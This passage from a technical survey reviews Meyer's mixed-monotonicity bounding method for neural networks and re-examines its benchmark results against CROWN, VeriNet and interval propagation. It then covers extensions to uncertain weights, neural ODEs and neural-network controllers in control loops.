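In the two-neuron example, the methods ranked differently on different input boxes, so finding out how often each one ranks first requires tests on many networks. The main measurements, from the 2022 version of Meyer's paper, cover trained ReLU and sigmoid networks and many random networks, some of which use SiLU.

### How the tests worked

Meyer compared Algorithm 1 with interval propagation, ReluVal, Neurify, VeriNet and CROWN. The original tools use different programming languages, so he reimplemented each one's bounding step in Matlab, following the paper that introduced it. He ran all of them on a laptop with a 1.80 GHz processor and 16 GB of memory.

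The trained networks come from the competition that Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021) describe in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*. All four classify handwritten digits from 784 pixels. Three are ReLU networks with 2, 4 or 6 hidden layers of 256 neurons, and the fourth has 6 hidden layers of 200 sigmoid neurons. For each network, Meyer bounded the ten outputs around each of 250 images, letting every pixel change by up to 0.03 for the ReLU networks and 0.012 for the sigmoid network.

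The random networks form two sets. The small set has 10,000 networks with 1 to 5 layers, up to 10 inputs and outputs, and up to 30 neurons per hidden layer. The large set has 1,000 networks with 5 to 10 layers, 500 to 1,000 inputs, and 100 to 200 neurons per hidden layer. Every input could change by 0.1 around a random centre. Meyer ran both sets with ReLU, tanh, ELU and SiLU.

He measured tightness by the 2-norm of the output widths. A box can have a smaller norm and still be worse for a particular property. For example, output widths of 0.1 and 1.4 have a smaller norm than widths of 1 and 1, although the second output is 40% wider. Most of the results are also percentages of wins, which don't show how much narrower the winning box was.

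### Digit networks

The table lists, for each of the other methods, the share of images for which Algorithm 1's bounds were at least as tight, followed by that method's average time per image. The last row gives the time for Algorithm 1.

| Method | ReLU, 2 hidden layers | ReLU, 4 hidden layers | ReLU, 6 hidden layers | Sigmoid, 6 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 100%, 0.012 s | 100%, 0.019 s | 100%, 0.025 s | 100%, 0.016 s |
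| ReluVal | 80%, 42 s | 74.8%, 62 s | 65.6%, 85 s | – |
| Neurify | 72.4%, 43 s | 72%, 62 s | 58.8%, 84 s | – |
| VeriNet | 70.4%, 0.012 s | 54%, 0.019 s | 15.6%, 0.026 s | 100%, 0.017 s |
| CROWN | 70.4%, 0.78 s | 54%, 4.1 s | 15.6%, 10 s | 100%, 5.7 s |
| Algorithm 1 | 15 s | 36 s | 69 s | 39 s |

On the ReLU networks, Meyer's intervals were 10 to 1,000 times tighter than those of interval propagation. Algorithm 1's bounds were at least as tight as CROWN's on 176 of the 250 images when the network had two hidden layers, but on only 39 when it had six. This decline is expected, because bounds on a network's derivatives loosen with every layer.

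Algorithm 1 was also slower than CROWN, taking 19 times as long on networks with two hidden layers and 7 times as long on those with six. On the deepest network, VeriNet matched CROWN's results in 0.026 seconds, while Algorithm 1 took 69 seconds.

VeriNet and CROWN have identical percentages on all three ReLU networks, which suggests that Meyer's versions of the two methods returned the same bounds. This would happen if both enclosed ReLU between parallel lines, as VeriNet does. The published CROWN instead adapts the slope of the lower line to each neuron's interval and can give different bounds. If Meyer's version left this out, he compared his method with a weaker one than CROWN.

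### Random networks

In the next table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of networks on which Algorithm 1's bounds were at least as tight as the other method's. The number in brackets is the percentage on which they were strictly tighter, and the difference between the two is the percentage of ties.

| Compared with | Small: ReLU | Small: tanh | Small: ELU | Small: SiLU | Large: ReLU | Large: tanh | Large: ELU | Large: SiLU |
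|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 100 (73) | 100 (71) | 100 (79) | 100 (79) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) |
| ReluVal | 68 (36) | – | – | – | 100 (0) | – | – | – |
| Neurify | 46 (16) | – | – | – | 2 (0) | – | – | – |
| VeriNet | 43 (12) | 32 (11) | 40 (19) | – | 0.1 (0) | 100 (0) | 98 (79) | – |
| CROWN | 43 (12) | 31 (10) | 38 (17) | – | 0.1 (0) | 100 (2) | 100 (100) | – |

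On the small ReLU networks, Algorithm 1 beat CROWN in 12% of cases, tied in 31% and lost in 57%. Meyer concludes that the methods complement each other, since interval propagation is consistently loose but none of the others always gives the tightest bounds. The small networks support this conclusion, because intersecting the bounds from Algorithm 1 and CROWN would have given tighter bounds than CROWN alone in at least 12% of cases.

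The results for the large networks support this claim less well. With ReLU, CROWN was strictly tighter on 999 of the 1,000 networks and took about a seventh of the time. With tanh, nearly all the comparisons were ties. Meyer attributes such ties to saturation, which occurs when the pre-activation interval extends so far on both sides of zero that every method bounds the output by roughly $-1$ and $1$. These ties account for most of the rise in the "at least as tight" percentages from the small to the large tanh networks.

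For SiLU, Algorithm 1 was compared only with interval propagation. On the small networks, its bounds were strictly tighter in 79% of cases, but it took 543 microseconds per neuron, about 42 times as long as interval propagation's 13. On the large networks, its bounds were never strictly tighter, and it took 33 milliseconds per neuron, about 1,800 times as long as interval propagation's 0.018. For a network of 1,000 neurons, Algorithm 1 would take about 33 seconds to compute the same box that interval propagation computes in 18 milliseconds.

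The large random networks may be a poor guide to trained ones, however. The digit networks are of similar size, and on those Algorithm 1 was far tighter than interval propagation. One likely reason is the size of the input box. A random network with 750 inputs and weights of average size 0.5 has first-layer pre-activation intervals about 75 wide, and the next layer widens them further. On intervals this wide, the slope bounds cover almost the full range of the activation's slopes, and treating several layers together cannot help. Training tends to make a network less sensitive to small changes in its input, and the digit images changed by only 0.03 per pixel. Meyer tested no trained SiLU network, so it is unclear whether one would behave like the trained ReLU networks or like the large random ones.

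### Numerical failures counted as wins

The 100% against VeriNet and CROWN on the sigmoid network is not a result about tightness. Both rewritten methods failed on all 250 images. Meyer traces the failure to the slope of the sigmoid, computed as

$$\frac{e^{-x}}{(1+e^{-x})^2}.$$

This formula overflows in Matlab below about $x = -710$. The similar formula for SiLU's derivative overflows in the same way in single precision. The equivalent formula $\sigma(x)(1-\sigma(x))$ returns zero, so the program could have continued with a horizontal line.

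Meyer attributes the extreme pre-activation bounds to the looseness of the two methods, but the failures persisted when he made the pixel changes 1,000 times smaller. A linear relaxation should be nearly exact on such a small box, because its two lines approach the curve as the interval shrinks. Actual pre-activations of $-710$ are also implausible here. The neurons in the later layers receive 200 numbers between 0 and 1, so their weights would have to average about $-3.5$. A fault in the rewritten code therefore seems more likely than a weakness in both methods. The real VeriNet and $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN support the sigmoid, and Bak and colleagues list both among the entrants for the benchmark that contains this network.

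CROWN's results on the large ELU networks have a similar problem, because CROWN returned no number for any of the 1,000 networks and the table counts each one as a strict win for Algorithm 1. Besides looseness, Meyer blames the way the original CROWN paper writes its lines, as $\alpha(z + \beta)$, which cannot represent a horizontal line except at height zero. Writing them as $\alpha z + \beta$ removes the restriction without changing the method.

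VeriNet returned bounds on the large ELU networks, and Algorithm 1's bounds were strictly tighter on 79% of them. This is Algorithm 1's best result against a linear relaxation on large networks. But VeriNet had no relaxation for ELU, so Meyer supplied one, and the result depends partly on how good that relaxation was.

### The 100% result for SiLU

In the table, Algorithm 1 was at least as tight as interval propagation on every network, as Meyer writes that he expected. For ReLU, tanh and ELU, induction over the layers proves it. Suppose the box for layer $l-1$ lies inside the one from interval propagation. The partial network $NN(l,l)$ has one layer, and each of its partial derivatives is a weight times a slope that is never negative. Every derivative is sign-stable, so Proposition 2 gives the exact range of each neuron over a box no larger than the one interval propagation uses. Intersecting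 this range with those from the longer partial networks can only shrink it.

The argument fails for SiLU. Proposition 2 adds an error term whenever a neuron's pre-activation interval contains SiLU's minimum, while Meyer's baseline, the repaired interval rule, stays exact. The printed algorithm therefore does not guarantee the 100%.

Algorithm 1 as printed is also unlikely to have reached 100% by luck. If each depth from 1 to 5 is equally likely, about 2,000 of the small networks have a single layer. On those, the repaired rule is exact for every output, and Algorithm 1 is strictly looser whenever the minimum lies inside any neuron's interval. The paper does not give the distribution of the weights, but if weights and biases are spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$, then by a rough calculation more than a third of the single-layer networks, or about 7% of the small set, have such a neuron. Algorithm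 1 should then score no more than about 93%.

Meyer refers to "approximately equal" bounds, so the comparison may have used a tolerance. This could hide some of these losses on small networks, where the error terms are often small, but hardly those expected on large networks. For a SiLU neuron with the pre-activation interval $[-35, 40]$, which has the width estimated above for the first layer, the repaired rule bounds the output by $[-0.28, 40]$. Proposition 2 has an error term of $0.0998 \cdot 75 \approx 7.5$ and gives $[-7.5, 47.5]$, which is 36% wider, and the later layers would add to the gap. Longer runs would be unlikely to make up for this, since they never improved on interval propagation for any large network with a monotone activation. The printed algorithm should therefore have lost on nearly every large SiLU network, but the table reports a tie on all 1,000.

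A different baseline would not explain the ties either. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) extends interval bounds to non-monotone activations by splitting each activation into a difference of two non-decreasing functions, and warns that bounding the two functions separately may loosen the result. On $[-35, 40]$ this split gives $[-0.28, 40.28]$, still much tighter than Proposition 2.

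The reported numbers are consistent with a program that also intersects the repaired rule's interval at each layer, or that uses the repaired rule instead of Proposition 2 for single layers. Such a program would never give looser bounds than interval propagation. It would tie with interval propagation on every single-layer network. These networks make up about 20% of the small set, and the table shows ties on 21% of the small SiLU networks. On large networks, where the longer runs contribute nothing, it would tie every time. The paper doesn't describe either use of the repaired rule, and mentions the rule for SiLU only as a way to compute the baseline. Meyer released the code on GitLab under the name MMRANN, but until someone checks it, whether the program works this way remains an open question.

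If the program did include the repaired rule, the 79% applies to the combined method. It would also be more impressive than it looks, because no method can improve on the repaired rule for a single layer. The combined method would have been strictly tighter on nearly all of the roughly 8,000 small networks with more than one layer. The paper does not report how much tighter it was.

Any of the strict wins could also be invalid, because the gap in the printed algorithm can produce intervals that miss true outputs, and these would count as wins in tests that compare only widths. Meyer reports no check of the intervals against sampled outputs, so the number of invalid wins, if any, is unknown.

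### What the running times measure

The times come from one Matlab implementation, and much of the time is probably overhead rather than arithmetic. For SiLU, interval propagation took 13 microseconds per neuron on the small networks and 18 on the large ones, although each neuron has at most 30 inputs in the small networks and at least 100 in the large ones. If arithmetic had taken most of the time, the time per neuron should have grown much more.

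Algorithm 1 seems to have a lot of overhead too. Counting operations as before, the deepest digit network needs about 2.4 billion multiplications, most of them in the corner evaluations. It took 69 seconds, which is about 35 million multiplications per second, while a laptop processor can do billions per second when it multiplies large matrices. The evaluations at different corners are independent, so a program could group them into large matrix multiplications or run them on a graphics processor. The factor of 1,800 on large SiLU networks is close to the 2,100 from the earlier operation count for ten layers of 100 neurons, but this is partly a coincidence because overhead inflates both times.

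Meyer writes that on small networks the methods other than CROWN are 10 to 20 times faster than his, but his measurements give factors between 14 and 50. The digit networks give better evidence of how running time grows with depth. From three layers to seven, counting the output layer, the time for Algorithm 1 grew 4.6-fold, slightly slower than the square of the depth. CROWN's time grew nearly 13-fold, while interval propagation's only doubled. The earlier operation counts suggest that Algorithm 1 would remain slower than both in any implementation.

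### Slope optimisation and splitting

Meyer tested only the first bounds that each method computes, but full verifiers also refine their bounds. The 2021 version of $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN optimised the slopes of its relaxations for the hidden layers and the output together, which, according to the tool's description in Bak and colleagues, can give tighter bounds than a typical linear-programming verifier. The tool then split neurons into cases and, where this was fast enough, computed the best possible bounds on hidden neurons with an integer-programming solver. VeriNet also split neurons, and used a linear-programming solver and a gradient-based search for counterexamples.

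Comparing against CROWN without optimised slopes favours Algorithm 1. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2024) treats the optimised version as tighter than plain CROWN both in theory and in practice. Against that version, Algorithm 1 could lose some of the comparisons it now ties or narrowly wins, though the optimisation takes many extra backward passes and would reduce CROWN's speed advantage. Optimisation can also make the choice of starting relaxation less important. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* tried to improve on the GELU relaxation in α-CROWN and found only a minimal difference once the program had optimised the parameters.

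The experiments did not split the input box, which could have put either method at a disadvantage. Algorithm 1 might gain more from splitting than interval propagation, as it did in the two-neuron example. The small random networks have at most ten inputs and would have suited such a test. Digit images have too many pixels to split, and the running time would also be a problem. Meyer's code takes 69 seconds for one box, so bounding 100 pieces would take almost two hours.

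Meyer also left to future work comparisons with shapes more complex than boxes, such as polyhedra and zonotopes. The competition tools ERAN and NNV use such shapes. These shapes can represent outputs that vary together, which even the tightest box cannot do.

### No later direct comparison for SiLU or GELU

As of October 2026, no known published experiment compares Meyer's algorithm with a linear relaxation on SiLU or GELU networks. Such a test became possible in 2022, when LinSyn provided tight linear bounds for both functions, but the tests of LinSyn and the newer shifting method compare linear relaxations only with one another.

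Meyer's later publications do not fill the gap. In his 2023 paper, Meyer writes that error-based symbolic interval propagation, the method in VeriNet, often outperforms mixed monotonicity when only the inputs are uncertain. This summary is less favourable to mixed monotonicity than the 2022 paper's, but it is based on the same experiments, and the symbolic method as he describes it covers only piecewise-linear and sigmoid-shaped activations. In his 2024 slides, *Safety verification of AI models and other AI works at ESTAS lab*, Meyer again calls the two approaches complementary in tightness. He lists the computing time as polynomial for mixed monotonicity and linear for symbolic propagation, and still names iterative splitting as a future direction. *Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2026) turns to networks that evolve in continuous time.

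The trained SiLU digit classifiers used to test LinSyn and shifting would be a natural first benchmark. They have 2,608 neurons, so at the 33 milliseconds per neuron that Meyer measured on large SiLU networks, one image would take about a minute and a half. Shifting took under six seconds per image with its initial lines, although on different hardware and software. The test would require either extending Algorithm 1 to convolutional layers or rewriting each convolutional layer as a fully connected layer with many zero weights. A fair test would also use the repaired interval rule at every layer and the corrected slope bounds, so that it measured a sound version of the method at its best.

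## Uncertain weights, continuous-time networks and control loops

Proposition 2 needs only a function and bounds on its partial derivatives, so the varying quantities don't have to be the network's inputs. Later work applies it, or its continuous-time counterpart, to networks with uncertain weights, networks that define a differential equation, and machines controlled by a network. The competing methods differ between these settings, and mixed monotonicity compares better with them in some than in others.

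### Weights as inputs

In 2023 Meyer extended the method to networks whose weights and biases are known only to lie in given intervals. A single bound then holds for every network with weights and biases in those intervals. Meyer suggests using this for safe training, which would find ranges of weights for which every network satisfies a property, and for network repair, which would find the smallest change to the weights that makes an unsafe network safe.

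The extension treats every uncertain weight and bias in a partial network as a further input, so the Jacobian needs a column for each one. The pre-activation $z_i = \sum_j w_{ij}h_j + b_i$ changes at the rate $h_j$ when only $w_{ij}$ changes, and at the rate 1 when only $b_i$ changes. For a partial network ending at layer $l$, the bounds before the last activation therefore consist of three blocks placed side by side:

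- the interval matrix $[W^{(l)}]$ times the Jacobian bounds of the preceding layers, for all earlier uncertain values,
- the intervals of the $h_j$, for the weights of layer $l$, and
- the identity matrix, for the biases of layer $l$.

The program then multiplies each row by its neuron's slope bounds, as before. The rest of Algorithm 1 stays the same. The extended version also takes its slope bounds from the intersected box, so it needs the same correction to be sound.

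In the two-neuron network from the earlier example, let $z = w_1\varphi(x+1) - w_2\varphi(x)$ with $x \in [0,1]$, $w_1 \in [0.99, 1.01]$ and $w_2 \in [0.49, 0.51]$. The derivative with respect to $w_1$ is $\varphi(x+1)$, which is positive, and with respect to $w_2$ it is $-\varphi(x)$, which is never positive. The derivative with respect to $x$ lies in $[0.445, 0.857]$. All three signs are known, so two evaluations give the exact range, $[0.724, 1.421]$. Interval propagation gives $[0.351, 1.779]$. The chain rule can establish the signs as long as $w_1$ stays within 0.25 of 1 and $w_2$ stays within 0.25 of 0.5.

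The method does much worse when a weight may have either sign. For example, a ReLU neuron that computes $\max(0, wx)$ with $w$ and $x$ both in $[-1, 1]$ has a true range of $[0, 1]$. Both partial derivatives lie in $[-1, 1]$, so the error term is $1\cdot 2 + 1\cdot 2 = 4$ and Proposition 2 gives $[-3, 5]$. A single ReLU neuron with fixed weights never has an error term.

### Symbolic intervals become multilinear

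Meyer found no existing method for feedforward networks to compare with, so he also extended the symbolic propagation used in VeriNet. When the weights are uncertain, the function it stores for each neuron changes from linear to multilinear, meaning linear in each variable separately but not in all of them together. This happens because the first layer contains products such as $w_{ij}x_j$, and each later layer multiplies these by its own uncertain weights.

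Meyer stores these functions in a matrix with one row per neuron and one column for every product that the scheme allows. With $n$ neurons in every layer, the matrix for layer $l$ has

$$1 + n + n^2 + \dots + n^{2l+1}$$

columns. For three layers of 20 neurons this is about 1.35 billion columns, and the full matrix would take up 215 GB.

Most of that matrix is empty, however. A neuron in the third layer depends on products of the form $w^{(3)}w^{(2)}w^{(1)}x$ along paths through the network. With $20^3 = 8{,}000$ such paths and some shorter products, each neuron has fewer than 9,000 terms. Meyer used sparse matrices, but Matlab's sparse format stores an index for every column, even an empty one, which takes about 11 GB here. A program that stored only the terms that occur could handle three layers easily. It would still fail on deep networks, since the number of paths grows as $n^l$.

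Multilinear functions are also harder to bound than linear ones. Both take their smallest value over a box at a corner, but the signs of the coefficients determine which corner only when the function is linear. Bounding each product separately and adding the results is fast but reintroduces dependency loss. For example, if $w \in [-1,1]$ and $x_1, x_2 \in [1,2]$, then $w(x_1 - x_2)$ lies in $[-1, 1]$, but bounding $wx_1$ and $wx_2$ separately gives $[-4, 4]$.

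Linear relaxations can avoid the growth by enclosing every product between two linear functions, which keeps the bounds linear in all uncertain values. The verifiers built on CROWN already have such rules for products. The 2020 paper on auto_LiRPA had applied linear relaxation to ranges of network parameters to train a network with a provably flat loss around its weights. Meyer's comparison therefore shows that mixed monotonicity beats one extension of symbolic propagation, but does not establish how it compares with linear relaxations in general.

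### Measurements with uncertain weights

Meyer tested both methods on ten random ReLU networks for each depth, with 20 neurons in every layer. He drew the bounds for all inputs, weights and biases at random within $[-1, 1]$. The widths in the table are 2-norms over the 20 outputs.

| Layers | Width, mixed monotonicity | Width, symbolic | Time, mixed monotonicity | Time, symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
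| 1 | 21.2 | 21.2 | 0.067 s | 0.79 s |
| 2 | 201 | 263 | 0.25 s | 368 s |
| 3 | 2,144 | out of memory | 0.64 s | – |
| 6 | $2.9 \times 10^6$ | – | 4.2 s | – |
| 10 | $4.4 \times 10^{10}$ | – | 18 s | – |

With two layers, mixed monotonicity gives an interval about a quarter narrower and is about 1,470 times faster, based on average times. Meyer reports a speedup of up to 7,000 times, which may come from a single favourable run.

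The tie at one layer is surprising because symbolic propagation is exact there, since every product occurs only once in each neuron. Proposition 2 is not exact when the intervals contain zero, as the neuron with range $[0,1]$ showed. If Meyer drew both limits of each interval independently and uniformly, about half of the intervals contain zero, so the printed algorithm should have given wider bounds. Like the ties on large SiLU networks, this one would make sense if the program also used the exact interval rule for single layers. Part of the advantage at two layers could then come from interval propagation, which Meyer did not test separately.

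The widths grow about tenfold with each layer, and at ten layers the average output interval is about $10^{10}$ wide. A bound this wide cannot prove any useful property of a network. However, much of the growth comes from the networks themselves, not from looseness in the bounds. The upper limit of a weight drawn in this way averages $1/3$, so a network with all its weights at their upper limits multiplies a typical positive signal by about $20/3$ at each layer, or roughly 26 million over nine layers. Any sound bound has to include the very large outputs of such networks. The experiment therefore measures how the computation scales, but gives little information about how tight the bounds would be for weights that vary slightly around trained values, which is the case that matters for repair.

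A second experiment used SiLU, which Meyer's version of symbolic propagation does not support. For a network with ten layers of 100 neurons, which has 101,000 uncertain weights and biases, mixed monotonicity took 2,844 seconds and 901 MB. Storing the Jacobian bounds for the ten partial networks that end at the last layer takes about 890 MB in double precision, which accounts for nearly all the memory. Meyer reports no widths for the SiLU networks.

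From the measurements, he estimates that time grows as $n^3L^3$ and memory as $n^3L^2$. The time estimate is probably too low for wide networks. Extending a Jacobian by one layer means multiplying an $n \times n$ matrix by a matrix with about $n^2$ columns for each earlier layer, which takes about $n^4$ multiplications per earlier layer. The measured exponent for time already rises with width. At ten layers, it is about 3.1 between widths 20 and 40 and about 3.4 between widths 80 and 100.

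### Neural ordinary differential equations

A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, uses a network to determine how fast a state changes:

$$\dot{x}(t) = f(x(t)).$$

The input of a neural ODE is the state of a differential equation at time 0, and the output is the state at a fixed later time $t_f$. A residual network, in which each block computes $u + f(u)$, takes one step of the simplest numerical method for solving this equation. Sayed (2026), in *Formal Verification of Neural ODE for Safety Evaluation in Autonomous Vehicles*, describes a bound on the difference between the two models that lets a safety proof for one be transferred to the other.

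Sayed and colleagues bound the state with the doubled system described earlier, now in continuous time. With a decomposition function $g$ for $f$, it is

$$\dot{\underline{x}} = g(\underline{x}, \overline{x}), \qquad \dot{\overline{x}} = g(\overline{x}, \underline{x}).$$

A single solution of this doubled system gives the lower and upper limits of a box that contains every possible state at each time. An ordinary solver only approximates this solution, so a strict guarantee would also need a bound on the solver's error.

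The conditions on $g$ are slightly weaker than for a single layer, because component $g_i$ has to increase in every entry of its first argument except entry $i$. Entry $i$ is exempt because a state must touch the lower limit of coordinate $i$ before it can leave the box there. At that moment $x_i = \underline{x}_i$, so $x_i$ has the same effect on its own rate for the state and for the limit. For the equation $\dot{x} = -x$, for example, the limits satisfy $\dot{\underline{x}} = -\underline{x}$ and $\dot{\overline{x}} = -\overline{x}$, and the box shrinks exactly as the true set does.

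One coordinate's influence on another can still make the box grow. The equations $\dot{x}_1 = -x_2$ and $\dot{x}_2 = x_1$ rotate every state around the origin without changing any distances. In the doubled system, the width of each coordinate grows at a rate equal to the width of the other. For a square with sides of length 1, the computed box therefore has width $e \approx 2.72$ at time 1, while the smallest box around the rotated square has width 1.38. After a full turn, the square is back where it started, but the computed box is about 535 times too wide. The excess width arises even though the derivatives are known exactly, because the method replaces a tilted set with an upright box at every moment.

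As in Proposition 2, the method constructs $g$ from Jacobian bounds. These bounds must hold at every state the trajectories reach between time 0 and $t_f$, so the program first needs a rough enclosure of those states.

### Boxes, zonotopes and star sets

Sayed and colleagues implemented the method in TIRA in several variants:

- The single-step variant solves the doubled system once, from time 0 to $t_f$.
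- The incremental variant divides the time into short steps and starts each one from the previous box.
- The boundary variant bounds each face of the input box separately. The solution map of the equation is continuous and invertible, so it sends the boundary of the input set to the boundary of the output set. Any box that contains the images of all the faces therefore contains the whole output set.
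- Sampled-data mixed monotonicity treats the final state as a function of the initial state. It bounds the derivatives of this function and evaluates it at corners, which makes it the closest relative of Proposition 2.

They compared these variants with CORA, which uses zonotopes, and NNV 2.0, which uses star sets. A zonotope is the image of a higher-dimensional cube under a linear map, and a star set is the image of a set defined by linear inequalities. Unlike a box, whose sides stay parallel to the axes, both can tilt with the flow.

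One test system is a two-dimensional spiral, and the other has five dimensions and a fixed point that attracts nearby states. The next table gives the size of each bound projected onto pairs of coordinates, where smaller is tighter. The slides give no unit for these figures, and the times are presumably in seconds.

| Method | Spiral: size | Spiral: time | Attractor: sizes for three pairs | Attractor: time |
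|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA, full set | 1.61 | 19.64 | 1.33, 1.11, 1.13 | 13.22 |
| CORA, boundary | 1.15 | 70.83 | 1.18, 0.99, 1.08 | 109.1 |
| NNV 2.0 | 1.71 | 17.25 | 2.52, 8.74, 2.43 | 11.98 |
| Mixed monotonicity, single-step | 24.59 | 0.66 | 2.29, 2.30, 1.79 | 0.83 |
| Mixed monotonicity, incremental | 24.59 | 63.13 | 2.29, 2.30, 1.79 | 25.41 |
| Mixed monotonicity, boundary | 12.05 | 2.84 | 2.29, 2.30, 1.79 | 7.06 |
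| Sampled-data, single-step | 12.14 | 0.95 | 33.57, 40.67, 8.05 | 1.34 |

The authors describe their method as trading tightness for efficiency. This is true for the spiral, where the single-step bound is about 15 times as large as CORA's, as expected for a rotating system. On the attractor, however, only CORA's bound is tighter. The single-step bound is smaller than NNV's for all three pairs of coordinates, and the program takes about a fourteenth of the time.

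The speed advantage also differs from some of the authors' figures. For the single-step variant on the spiral, the poster lists speedups of 25 times over CORA and 6 times over NNV, but these match the times of the boundary variant, with CORA also working from the boundary. Compared with the full-set versions, the single-step variant is about 30 times as fast as CORA and 26 times as fast as NNV. On the attractor, the quoted speedup of 131 times is also over CORA's boundary version, and the speedup over its full-set version is about 16 times.

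The incremental variant takes up to 96 times as long as the single-step variant and gives the same bounds. This is expected if the decomposition function stays the same, because restarting the doubled system from the box it has reached continues the same solution. Shorter steps could help only if the program used them to compute narrower Jacobian bounds for each step.

Bounding the faces separately halves the size on the spiral but does not help on the attractor. A box in $n$ dimensions has $2n$ faces, so this takes 4 runs for the spiral and 10 for the attractor. The measured runtimes are 4.3 and 8.5 times those of the single-step variant, respectively.

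Two systems are too few for a general ranking. Both use tanh, so neither tests the method on SiLU, although the method would need only the corresponding derivative bounds. The comparison omits GAINS, the method from *Efficient Robustness Verification of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, which propagates bounds through a graph of the steps a numerical solver may take. The comparison also predates *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026), which uses CROWN to bound a network inside a Taylor model, a polynomial with an interval for the remaining error. The Taylor model keeps a linear dependence on the initial state that a box discards.

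Mixed monotonicity is fast enough to run many times on smaller input boxes. *TNODEV* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2026) uses this in a verifier that first searches for a counterexample, then bounds the output. If the result is inconclusive, the verifier splits the input box and tries again. The user can choose among three splitting rules, and a scheduler runs the pieces in parallel. The paper compares the tool with NNV 2.0 on digit classifiers that contain neural ODEs. The tool also accepts a neural ODE controlled by a second network.

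### A network inside a control loop

In a control loop, a network $N$ reads the state of a machine and chooses a control input $u = N(x)$. The machine, which engineers call the plant, then changes according to

$$\dot{x} = f(x, N(x), w),$$

where $w$ stands for disturbances such as wind. The aim is to show that the machine reaches its target or avoids an obstacle from every initial state in a box.

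The simplest approach bounds $N$ over the current box and then treats the control input as an independent disturbance. This ignores the controller's reaction to the state. Suppose $\dot{x} = x + u$ and $u = -2x$. The loop is stable because it reduces to $\dot{x} = -x$. But if $u$ can take any value in its range, the upper limit changes at the rate $\overline{x} - 2\underline{x}$ and the lower limit at $\underline{x} - 2\overline{x}$. The width of the box then grows as $e^{3t}$, while the true width shrinks as $e^{-t}$.

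Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, combine the two approaches that Meyer compared. They use an existing verifier to bound the network and a decomposition function to bound the plant. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy*, give the steps for a version that no longer needs a hand-made decomposition function:

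1. CROWN computes a lower and an upper linear function for the controller, $\underline{C}x + \underline{d} \le N(x) \le \overline{C}x + \overline{d}$, valid over the current box.
2. For each limit of each coordinate, the program fixes that coordinate at the limit and lets the others vary. It evaluates the two linear functions on this face of the box, which gives an interval for the control input.
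3. Interval arithmetic on the plant's equations turns the face and this interval into a rate of change for the limit.
4. A solver moves all the limits forward together.

Using faces solves the problem in the one-dimensional example. At the upper limit, the controller's output is $-2\overline{x}$, so the limit changes at the rate $-\overline{x}$, which is exact. CROWN needs to run only once per box because its linear functions are valid on every face.

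They tested this on a model of a vehicle with four state variables, steered by a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The network was trained to imitate a slower controller that drives to the origin around a circular obstacle. Computing bounds for 1.25 seconds of driving took 0.030 seconds on average, fast enough to repeat while the vehicle moves.

Faces do not help when the controller cancels the effect of a different coordinate. Suppose $\dot{x}_1 = x_2 + u$ and $u = -x_2$, with $x_2 \in [0, 1]$, so the true rate is zero. Fixing $x_1$ still leaves $x_2$ free, so the control input lies in $[-1, 0]$ and the program bounds the rate by $[-1, 1]$. This is dependency loss between the plant and its controller. The interaction-aware method of Jafarpour and colleagues substitutes the controller's linear functions into a linear bound on the plant before computing any intervals. The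 coefficient of $x_2$ is then $1 - 1 = 0$, and the bound is exact. They tested the method on vehicle platoons with up to 200 state variables in total.

Their theory assumes activation slopes between 0 and 1, which covers ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid but not SiLU, whose slope can be negative. But the doubled system uses only the linear bounds on the controller, so any sound relaxation of SiLU, such as those from LinSyn or shifting, should be able to supply them.

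Other papers add to the same framework. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) adds a method for deciding how to split the set of states. *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (2025) deals with a controller that solves an optimisation problem at every moment and is hard to bound directly. It trains a network to imitate the controller, bounds the loop with the network in the controller's place, and enlarges the result to allow for the difference between the two.

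These methods apply mixed monotonicity to the plant, which often has few state variables and known equations, and linear relaxations to the controller network, which has many neurons. None of them applies Meyer's corner bound to the network.

### Bounds on a graphics processor

immrax is a toolbox for this kind of analysis that runs on graphics processors. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2024), in *immrax*, built it on JAX, a Python library that can compile a function, differentiate it or run it on many inputs at once. A user writes the plant's equations as ordinary code, and immrax converts them into a function that bounds them over a box. It can do this by interval arithmetic or from bounds on the Jacobian. It then constructs the doubled system automatically.

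Here too, interval propagation defines a decomposition function for mixed monotonicity if its bounds never loosen when the box shrinks and are exact when the box is a single point.

Dependency loss makes the bounds vary with how the user writes the equations. On $[-1, 1]$, Harapanahalli and colleagues get $[0, 4]$ for $(x+1)^2$ but $[-1, 4]$ for the equivalent $x^2 + 2x + 1$.

The next table compares immrax with ReachMM, the group's earlier program, on a similar vehicle model. Dividing the range of each of the four state variables into $k$ parts gives $k^4$ pieces. All times are in seconds, and all runs use the same simple solver.

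| Pieces | ReachMM | immrax, ordinary processor | immrax, graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.048 | 0.011 | 0.018 |
| 81 | 3.44 | 0.627 | 0.031 |
| 1,296 | 55.8 | 11.1 | 0.198 |

The GPU is slower than the CPU for a single piece but 56 times as fast for 1,296 pieces, which it bounds in about 11 times the time it needs for one. Splitting therefore increases running time much less than it does in Meyer's Matlab code, at least for systems with few state variables. Compiling the program takes additional time at the start.

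JAX can also differentiate the computed bounds with respect to the controller's settings, so an optimiser can search for a controller whose bounds satisfy a requirement. Harapanahalli and colleagues demonstrate this with a simple linear controller for a pendulum that has to swing up and stay near the top although its motor's torque may be off by 2%. Setup and compilation took 148 seconds, and 100 optimisation steps took 2.6 seconds. The researchers leave training neural controllers to future work.

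immrax does not bound rounding errors, so a formal proof would also need the outward rounding described earlier.

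## Networks built as a difference of two monotone networks

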